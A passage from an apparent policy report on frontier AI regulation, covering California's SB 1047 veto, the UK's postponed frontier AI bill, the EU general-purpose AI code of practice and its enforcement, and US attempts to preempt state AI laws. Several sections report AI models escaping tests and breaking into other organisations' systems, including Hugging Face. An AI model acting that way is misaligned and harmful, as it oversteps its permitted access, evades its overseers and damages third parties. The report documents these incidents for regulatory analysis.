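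The group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety and security practices, their testing before release and the sources of their training data. It called for independent assessments of models, legal protection for outside researchers who carry them out in good faith, protection for employees who report dangers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents to the government. The group considered training compute a useful measure for deciding what a law should cover, but advised legislators to combine it with other measures for most purposes and to update thresholds as the technology changed.

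Olle's fear was therefore only partly justified. SB 1047 had also included published protocols, incident reports, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, but the group did not recommend the bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The group's advice on thresholds supported Newsom's complaint that compute alone was a crude test, but not the idea that a law based partly on compute was worthless.

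### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom plausibly vetoed the bill simply because he disagreed with it. Respected scientists had told him that the field lacked reliable tests, and he signed 17 narrower AI bills in the weeks before the veto. Consumer Watchdog's *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It* lists some of them, including one that made developers disclose information about their training data and another that required political committees to label advertisements made with AI. The article, which is critical of Newsom, notes that he also vetoed several other technology bills. These decisions are consistent with a willingness to accept rules for specific, known problems but not broader ones.

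Newsom's objection to regulating by size cannot have been decisive, since he later signed SB 53, which also regulates by size. His objection about evidence is more consistent with that decision. Making a developer publish its plans requires less scientific certainty than forbidding a release, and by 2025 he had the expert report.

Deference to Congress is the easiest explanation to reject. Newsom wrote that he disagreed with those who saw no role for California, and that a California-only approach might "well be warranted" if Congress did not act. Lofgren still praised him in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), where she repeated that the issue belonged at the federal level. Newsom might have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Pelosi and Lofgren, but because he openly rejected their argument about jurisdiction, that would have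 been deference to two political allies rather than to Congress.

Concern for the state's economy is a better-supported explanation for the veto. Before criticising the bill in his veto message, Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. In another veto message in 2024, he cited a budget shortfall of $44.9 billion, and California's income tax revenue depends heavily on how well technology investors and employees are doing. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told POLITICO that this made him unlikely to sign a bill with so much organised opposition. He had also cited competitiveness in opposing other bills, including restrictions on self-driving trucks.

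Newsom could have sincerely believed the warning about economic harm, but the evidence for it was weak. CalChamber put the potential loss of future tax revenue in the "tens of millions of dollars" but offered no calculation, and even $90 million would have been only 0.2 per cent of the shortfall. The larger fear was that companies would leave. The head of the start-up Nous Research, who had signed the open letter, said that his company had begun moving its offices out of the state. But Wiener had maintained throughout that the bill would apply to any covered developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, so moving an office would not have been an easy way to avoid it.

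The role of presidential ambition is harder to test. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who had worked for Wiener, told POLITICO that angering technology donors would be "a scary thing" for someone considering a run for the White House. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, told KQED that Newsom would be thinking about how people would judge him in five or ten years, but also suggested that a governor who could not predict the bill's effects might simply have chosen the safer course. Ambition could also have been a reason to sign. Alexander cites a poll, worded jointly by people on both sides, in which Californians supported the bill by 62 per cent to 25. Newsom was still a likely presidential candidate when he signed SB 53 a year later, so ambition on its own does not explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other.

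Donor influence alone also fails to explain the veto, because Newsom had the same friends in the technology industry in 2025, when he signed SB 53 even though several business associations had opposed it or demanded changes. Pressure from companies and investors could still have mattered in 2024, because SB 1047 threatened them with heavier duties and they fought it harder. They gave Newsom arguments, a large group of allies and an economic warning that he was already inclined to believe. Most likely, their campaign reinforced his existing reluctance to burden the industry, and doubts about the science gave him another reason to veto the bill. The evidence cannot establish whether he would have signed it without the campaign, because the duties the companies resisted were also the ones with the weakest scientific support.

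## The United Kingdom's promised frontier AI bill

Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for frontier developers before it won the July 2024 general election. By the start of December 2026 its government had not published a bill, although no minister had announced dropping the plan. Without a published text, researchers can't trace what ministers cut between versions, as they can for SB 1047. Information about the bill comes from politicians' public statements and unnamed sources who spoke to reporters.

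### What the bill was supposed to do

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Computer Weekly). The new government repeated the idea more cautiously in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, in which the monarch read out its planned laws for the coming session of Parliament. It would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Many people had expected a full AI bill that day, Euronews (2024) reported. The programme contained more than 35 bills but no specific AI law, according to Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024). Neither the speech nor its briefing notes explained what the requirements would be (Bird & Bird, *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*).

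Most of the detail came from Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election. In opposition he had said that Labour would make frontier developers report their plans to train models beyond certain capabilities, test them under independent oversight and protect them with strong information security. In February 2024 he promised a statutory code that would oblige companies to share information about their tests, according to Bird & Bird. Labour did not intend to disrupt the existing voluntary commitments but wanted to make sure that companies kept them, as another law firm explained in Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*

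In November 2024, Kyle was still describing a narrow law. He told a Financial Times conference that the bill would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding. He also wanted to give the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested frontier models, more independence from ministers. Later press reports largely matched this description. *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, an article on the delay by the Romanian news agency Mediafax, describes a short bill that would have required companies to submit models such as those behind ChatGPT to the institute for testing.

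A duty to hand over a model for testing would have gone further than SB 53, which lets developers write their own test plans. But none of these descriptions mentions a compute threshold, a penalty or a power to stop a release after a bad test result. The bill might have been much less strict than SB 1047, or ministers might not have decided those points.

### Two years of postponement

| Date | Expected timing or government position | Basis |
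|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Legislation, with no date | King's Speech |
| November 2024 | Legislation within the next year | Kyle, on the record |
| End of 2024 | Draft bill ready for publication | Unnamed Labour sources, speaking afterwards |
| February 2025 | No bill before the summer | Unnamed Labour sources |
| June 2025 | A larger bill in the next session of Parliament | Press reports of Kyle's plans |
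| Late 2025 | A public consultation | Later press account |
| August 2026 | Binding rules if voluntary arrangements prove inadequate | AI minister Kanishka Narayan, on the record |
| November 2026 | An international agreement on AI safety | Prime Minister Andy Burnham, on the record |

The government's position began to change visibly in February 2025. On 11 February, Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance had criticised heavy regulation. About 60 other countries signed, including China. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The prime minister's spokesman, asked whether Britain was following the United States, said he was not aware of the American reasons for refusing. The declaration was not binding, so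 signing it would not have committed Britain to a frontier AI law.

Three days later, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). He said it would focus on serious threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to test frontier models, which was the work the bill was supposed to support.

Later that month, unnamed Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers had meant to publish the bill before Christmas but now did not expect it before the summer. The sources said ministers were delaying because they wanted to align with the Trump administration. One source said there were still no firm proposals for what the law would contain. A government spokesperson said the government remained committed to legislation and was refining proposals for a public consultation.

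By June, according to Mediafax, Kyle instead wanted a "comprehensive" bill that would also deal with copyright. The government had proposed letting AI developers train models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Elton John, Paul McCartney and Kate Bush were among the artists who objected. The House of Lords, Parliament's unelected second chamber, tried to use a separate bill on data to make companies disclose which protected works they used. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, a 2026 legal commentary, reports that AI and copyright dominated the final exchanges between the two houses. Ministers rejected the Lords' amendment but promised economic and technical assessments and a cross-party group on the subject.

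That decision tied a small bill to a much harder dispute over copyright. The testing duty would have affected a few companies that already gave AISI access to their models. Copyright rules would affect many more developers, as well as every writer, musician and publisher whose work might be used to train a model. The government now had to finish its assessments before it could settle those rules. The communications consultancy SEC Newgate warned that the larger bill might not appear until mid-2026.

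Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary in September 2025. The consultation that ministers had said to expect that autumn did not appear, according to *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion piece published by Computer Weekly in spring 2026. The article complained that about 20 months had passed with "no bill, no consultation and very little comment", and predicted that the King's Speech due in May would not contain an AI bill. No bill followed in the new session, and the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 did not list one.

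### A delay that needed no vote

Labour had won more than 400 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons, so it could probably have passed a short testing bill if it had introduced one. But ministers choose which government bills to introduce, and they control most of the Commons' time. A promise in a King's Speech is political and has no legal deadline, and the words "seek to establish" had committed the government only to try.

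British ministers could postpone their proposed bill without publishing it, and at each stage could say that they still intended to legislate. Supporters therefore had no text to defend, and Labour MPs never had to choose between the manifesto and their leaders. In the United States, by contrast, Newsom had to decide on SB 1047 by a fixed date and explained his veto in writing, and Ted Cruz was opposing a published bill with named sponsors when he helped to stop the Future of AI Innovation Act.

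Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a private member's bill in September 2026 that was far more ambitious than Labour's promised testing duty. It would ban systems able to seriously damage national security by overcoming or evading the human authorities responsible for it, and would restrict the resources needed to build them. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Private members' bills, which ordinary MPs may introduce, get little debating time and rarely become law without government support, and Mondaq judged that this one was unlikely to progress far without it.

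### Burnham's government and its critics in Parliament

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. His priorities were the cost of living, the transfer of power to the regions and social care, according to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026). He abolished the technology department and spread its work across government. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that members of the Lords questioned ministers about this within days. In September ministers admitted that parts of the old department had not yet been reassigned, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026).

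By then the case for a law had become more urgent, because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Narayan told Reuters in August that Britain could adopt binding rules if the voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public, as IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reported. He did not say what would count as failure. In September Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. He wanted to add it to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly sets security rules for essential services and data centres.

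The government rejected this "kill switch". Its spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026). This is a reasonable objection to relying on a national off switch but a weaker argument against compulsory testing, because a company that wants to sell a model in Britain has a reason to comply even if it trained the model abroad. The EU already imposes duties on developers outside its territory.

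Pressure from Parliament had been growing. SEC Newgate counted more than 100 MPs and peers who had joined calls for urgent regulation of frontier AI. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses, called for a new AI bill, and peers complained that the comprehensive law promised under Starmer had not arrived.

Narayan answered some of this criticism on 12 October. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, promising changes to the cyber bill so that officials could identify and review serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or duty on developers. Even the reporting duty, she said, might apply only to operators of essential services that suffered an attack. In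 that case, a developer whose model had caused the attack would not have to report it.

The most detailed criticism came on 18 November from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Seven of its eleven members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belonged to the governing party. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised AISI's expertise but concluded that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. AISI is not a regulator, and voluntary cooperation could not guarantee that it would see a model before release or learn of an incident, or that a company would act if AISI judged a model more dangerous than the company did.

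The committee identified ten gaps. Labour's original bill, as Kyle had described it, would have addressed the lack of a legal right to examine models, and might have helped with independent checks on companies' safety claims. But there is no sign that it would have given officials the power to halt a release, controlled the use of models inside a company or protected whistleblowers, all of which the committee wanted the government to consider. After two years of delay, the bill had still not become law.

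Burnham's response on 30 November was much more alarmed than anything the government had said before. He told the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other Commons committees, that AI was close to being able to improve itself without human involvement. AISI had written to him the day before that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it called this highly uncertain. The prime minister also said that some people in the leading laboratories had told him "intervention is needed", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

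He proposed four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent verification, and keeping AI a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors. He wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on them during Britain's presidency in 2027. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions the cyber bill but does not announce a domestic bill requiring frontier developers to follow the principles. The government again asked companies to be transparent and to work with AISI, which had been able to rely on little more than such requests since 2023.

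### Washington, investment and copyright

The best-supported explanation for the postponement in February 2025 is that the government wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington. Unnamed people inside the Labour Party gave that reason, and it fits Britain's refusal to sign in Paris, but the government did not confirm it. Mediafax gives the same reason but was probably relying on British reporting, so it adds little independent support. In February 2026 the law firm Lewis Silkin said it suspected that a "Washington effect" explained the lack of legislation (Davé, 2026, *AI Report Card Update!*).

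American policy explains at most part of the delay. The draft missed its Christmas date before Trump took office, and by February there were still no firm proposals. Trump's election in November 2024 could have made ministers hesitate, but slow drafting is just as plausible a cause. Britain was also negotiating a trade agreement with the United States in early 2025. The short bill did not return after the two governments announced an agreement in May, but ministers still had other economic business with Washington.

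The government's hope of attracting AI companies overlapped with this concern. Starmer presented AI as a source of productivity and jobs in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on a programme he had launched in January 2025. Davé counted 38 of the programme's 50 recommendations as carried out within a year, and none of the 50 was to create a stronger AI law. This is good evidence of Starmer's priorities, but only press reports link those priorities directly to the bill. A testing duty would have added little immediate burden for companies that were already cooperating. Ministers may have worried more about the signal the bill would send to investors, or about what Parliament would add to it. Neither Mediafax nor Davé identifies a company that asked for the delay, so there is less evidence of direct corporate pressure than in California.

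Copyright explains why the bill grew in 2025 and then became harder to finish, but not why ministers missed their first date, before they had decided to combine the two subjects. They could have kept the testing duty separate, though peers might have tried to attach copyright amendments to that bill too. Changes of minister mattered even later. Kyle had been in charge for more than a year when he left, and Burnham's reorganisation came two years after the King's Speech. But LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reports that Burnham admitted he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the cabinet, which suggests that a frontier bill was not among his first concerns.

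Renaming AISI was more likely a sign of the government's new priorities than a cause of the delay. A body concerned with weapons and cyberattacks needs access to models at least as much as one concerned with bias. The government also kept spending heavily on AISI. The Associated Press reported that its budget was about eight times that of its American counterpart (*UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, WSOC-TV).

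By late 2026, deference to Trump had become a less convincing explanation. Burnham was publicly calling for international guardrails that Trump had dismissed, but he still did not promise a British frontier law. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Britain also depended on American cooperation to test frontier models. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining them, and AISI had only recently resumed that work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Ministers might reasonably have feared that a compulsory scheme would provoke another interruption, although the first had happened without one, and the voluntary arrangements gave AISI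 no legal right to access.

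## The European Union in 2025: the code of practice and the calls for delay

While British ministers postponed a bill they had not published, the European Union had to put an enacted law into effect. Under the compromise of 2023, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were due to begin on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could start enforcing them a year later. Companies that wanted lighter rules could ask the EU to delay those dates. They could also try to influence the code of practice, which tells developers how to show that they comply.

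### From general duties to instructions

The Act describes the duties for models with systemic risk only in general terms. A developer must, for example, provide adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents without undue delay. The final text of the code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is much more specific. A company that signs it must report within two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, within five days after a serious cybersecurity breach and within ten days after a death. It must also protect its models against insiders, and against a team of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

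The code also bars a signatory from developing, releasing or using a model unless it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. If they are not acceptable, the signatory has to add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary withhold or recall it. This resembles SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but under the code each company writes its own criteria, as in the Seoul commitments.

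Unlike the Seoul commitments, the code lets a regulator examine the company's reasoning. The company has to justify its decision in a report to the AI Office, normally by the day of release and without redactions. The public may learn much less, because the company has to publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. California's SB 53, by contrast, makes publication one of the main duties.

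Signing the code is voluntary. A developer that does not sign must still meet its duties under the Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, has to demonstrate compliance by other means.

### Who wrote it

Thirteen independent experts drafted the code with contributions from more than 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They led four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. They began in September 2024 and published three drafts for comment. The code was due in May 2025, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), but the final text appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began.

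Everyone in the process could send written comments, but *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) says that a few leading American companies also had private meetings with the Commission and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati worked for The Future Society, a group that favours AI regulation. Earlier that spring, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had complained that big technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages".

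Changes between drafts of the code are weaker evidence of a concession than amendments to a bill. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs warned that they might not yet have dealt with passages that were unchanged, and that suggestions they had adopted might later be dropped.

### The third draft and the final text

The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, was already lighter than the second. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that it narrowed outside evaluations and dropped the performance indicators, which would have measured how well companies kept their commitments. Some industry groups still called the outside assessments "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported that twelve European digital associations also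 wanted lighter reporting duties.

Microsoft's *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* contains the most detailed requests that are publicly available. Microsoft sent it to Germany's economy ministry on 8 April. The Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German register of lobbyists, lists it among seven papers on the Act that Microsoft sent to German ministries between December 2024 and October 2025. The table compares the paper's main requests, and one from the other side, with the result.

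| Provision | Third draft, March 2025 | Request | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | On the list of risks that every signatory must assess | Microsoft: make it optional | Still on the list |
| Risks to fundamental rights | Assessment voluntary | Members of the European Parliament: make it compulsory | Companies must consider these risks but decide which ones are systemic |
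| Outside evaluation | Required before and after release | Microsoft: make it optional | Required, with exceptions |
| Near misses | Companies must report them | Microsoft: make reporting voluntary | No separate reports |
| Early assessment of each model | Due four weeks after notifying the Commission | Microsoft: remove it | Removed; companies review their general safety framework at least once a year |

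Microsoft's strongest argument against requiring outside evaluation was that the Act lets developers choose between internal and external testing, and that there were few qualified outside experts. In 2023 it had also asked legislators to delete references to independent experts. The chairs still kept the requirement, which was in the third draft according to techUK (2025), a British trade association. A signatory that uses no outside evaluator before release must explain to the AI Office which of two exceptions applies. For companies that signed, the code restored some of the outside checking that negotiators had left out of the Act.

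The rules that apply after release are also fairly demanding. Unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed, the developer must give independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 working days.

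Microsoft had more success with near misses, events that could have become serious incidents but did not. It argued that the Act covers only confirmed incidents. The final text does not require a company to report an isolated near miss, but the company has to mention near misses to the AI Office if they form a pattern connected with a serious incident. It also has to consider near misses when it reviews its own risks.

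The code also became shorter, going from 16 commitments for models with systemic risk in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to ten in the final text. Microsoft had asked the chairs to merge overlapping commitments, but many others also wanted a simpler code, so the change cannot be credited to Microsoft alone. The German industry association Bitkom (2025) welcomed the simplification but still complained of vague testing duties and too much paperwork.

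The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, but the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the draft's list of selected risks omitted discrimination and privacy. Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, to protest that assessing various risks to rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary" (quoted in Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

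The final version requires companies to consider risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, such as risks of discrimination and risks to privacy and democratic processes. Companies then decide which of these risks are systemic for their model, so a company could consider discrimination and set it aside. It cannot set aside the four risks that the code specifies: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The legislators therefore regained some of what the third draft had removed. The change followed their protest and addressed its subject, which is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that the protest helped.

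### Meta, Washington and the request for a pause

Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign the code, five months before the text was final. Vice President Vance gave his Paris speech the same month. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that some people in the EU had started to judge the code by how many big companies would sign it, which let companies weaken it by threatening to refuse. They also thought some American companies were refusing to show support for the Trump administration. The threat probably gave companies some leverage during the drafting, but not enough to win Microsoft's two largest requests.

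In early July, a week before the code appeared, dozens of European companies went further and signed a letter asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years, including its rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. They complained that EU rules were unclear and overlapped. The signatories included Mistral, the aircraft maker Airbus and ASML, which makes machines for producing chips. This was another change of position for Mistral, whose chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had said earlier that year, in an interview cited by Nemitz and Oueslati, that Europe's main problems were a fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, not regulation.

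The Commission refused the pause, and the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August as planned. Euronews reported that 26 companies had signed the code by then. The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, whose home governments had opposed binding rules for their models in 2023. It includes no large Chinese developers.

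Meta still refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, as it had said it would (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), and objected to the copyright rules. xAI therefore has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

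Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the American government had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Most of the leading American developers signed anyway. They had a practical reason, since signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi. A company that did not sign would have the same legal duties and would have to persuade the AI Office that its own methods were good enough.

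### What the Omnibus postponed

A year later the European companies got much of the delay they wanted, though not for general-purpose models. In July 2026 the EU enacted the AI Omnibus, which amended the AI Act to postpone the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to December 2027. It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems built into products that other EU safety laws cover, from August 2027 to August 2028.

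The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models or their enforcement. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, confirms that the Commission's powers over the developers of these models took effect on 2 August 2026, the original date. Companies whose text and image generators were already on the market had four extra months to add machine-readable marks to the generators' output. That duty applies to the finished product, not to the safety of the underlying model.

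The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

### Why the dates for general-purpose models held

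Opponents of a bill can often win by preventing a decision, as Ted Cruz helped to do in the US Senate in December 2024. Opponents of a law already in force with fixed dates have a harder task, because its duties begin unless someone changes it. To grant the pause the companies requested in July 2025, the Commission would have had to propose an amendment and get it through Parliament and the Council in about a month. Some of the legislators whose support it would have needed had just protested that the code was too weak.

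A fixed start date helps a law take effect on time but does not guarantee it. The EU had a year and enough votes to pass the Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk duties shortly before the first of them were due to start.

The case for delay was also stronger for the high-risk rules, which affect companies across the European economy and depend largely on national authorities for enforcement. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their point of contact, according to 高. In November, the Commission was still asking for comments on a form that some users of high-risk systems will have to complete.

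Governments had less to prepare for the rules on the most capable models, because the AI Office supervises their developers directly. These rules also affected few European companies. The code's chairs had assumed that only 5 to 15 developers worldwide would have duties for systemic risk, although they warned that the Act's compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. Airbus had more reason to worry about the high-risk rules than about a duty to test frontier models.

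Lobbying had more effect on decisions that did not require a new law. The chairs could remove a reporting duty from the code without a vote in Parliament, and they missed their May deadline without breaching the Act's timetable. The Commission also has discretion over how strictly it enforces the Act. It accepted in its *General FAQ* that companies might need time to carry out all the commitments they had signed, such as the cybersecurity measures.

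### The first four months of enforcement

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to test models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers under the Act (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For models that were on the market before August 2025, it cannot enforce the rules until August 2027. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, the chairs had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit.

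The powers took effect just after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

The AI Office sent its first formal questions in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler is probably right, since his firm represents developers in their dealings with the office. Some of the questions concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the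 required summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on outside organisations. Some lawyers doubted that it had the authority, because they read the Act as covering only models on the market and not those still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Act does not apply during a test, but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. A court may eventually have to decide whether the official is right. If not, the Act has a serious gap, because a model can do damage before its developer decides to sell it.

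The Commission's questions were a stage before an investigation, although both that article and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describe them as one. On 9 November Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could open investigations later, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Three days earlier, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and which models were responsible. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* adds that the Commission asked how the companies had changed their practices.

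Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and had incomplete information. A duty to report every near miss might have helped, since a harmless escape can reveal the same weakness as a harmful one. She also said that the Act requires outside testing of very capable models. Her interpretation goes further than Microsoft's, under which developers may choose internal testing. If the Commission enforces it, refusing to sign the code will not free Meta from outside evaluation.

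Pressure for stricter enforcement was growing by late November 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to European leaders from three AI policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, who had supported SB 1047. The signatories wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. At the start of December, the Commission had publicly gone no further than requesting information.

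## Attempts to bar state AI laws, 2025 and after

The United States has no national equivalent of the EU's rules for general-purpose models, which apply in every member state. Its only statutes on frontier safety have come from individual states. From May 2025, Republican leaders in Congress and President Trump tried to stop states from regulating AI. They twice failed to pass a ban in Congress that year, and Trump then issued an executive order that threatened states with lawsuits and loss of funding. In 2026 some Republicans offered federal safety duties in exchange for limits on state laws, but by December Congress had enacted neither.

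### How preemption can weaken safety law

Under a doctrine called preemption, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. The effect on safety depends on what Congress puts in place of the state rules. Suppose California requires a developer to have an audit every year, and Congress then requires one every two years. California's annual audit still applies if the federal law lets states set stricter rules; otherwise the developer needs only the federal audit. If Congress bars states from regulating AI but sets no audit rule, the developer needs no audit, even if California never repeals its law.

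The bans that Congress considered in 2025 would have left developers in that last position. They would also have prevented states from responding to new dangers while the bans were in force.

| Measure | Limit on state AI laws | Federal safety duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Ten-year ban | None | Senate rewrote it |
| Senate budget bill, June 2025 | Loss of federal grants for states that regulated | None | Senate removed it by 99 to 1 |
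| Defence bill, late 2025 | Federal ban | None | House leaders left it out |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and loss of some broadband money | None | Trump signed it |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Three-year bar on laws about model development | Safety plans, incident reports, audits | Authors divided it into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bar on new duties in three areas | Similar, with emergency orders to stop a model | In committee |
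| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only weaker state laws give way | Wider reporting and audits | Outline published |

### The case for a single national law

The usual argument for preemption is the burden of differing state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Some state rules also conflict. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reported that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave the example of laws that require a service to verify its users' ages while restricting the personal information it could use to do so. He said small firms suffer most from such conflicts and may withdraw from some states.

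CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the figure depends almost entirely on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity. For frontier developers, the cost of differing rules has probably been small so far. Bullock notes that the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois are substantially identical, and their main duties fall on a few very large companies.

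The national-security argument is stronger. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon endangers people in every state, and Bullock argues that only the federal government has the resources and constitutional authority to oversee the technology. Illinois's new law, for example, requires audits, but developers pay their own auditors, who Bullock expects will compete for customers by being lenient. No agency has explicit power to write detailed rules. He also points to June 2026, when the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from everyone. Officials improvised because no law was designed for such a case, and Anthropic had no proper procedure for contesting the decision.

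However, this argument supports a strong federal law, which a ban on state laws does not create. Even Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

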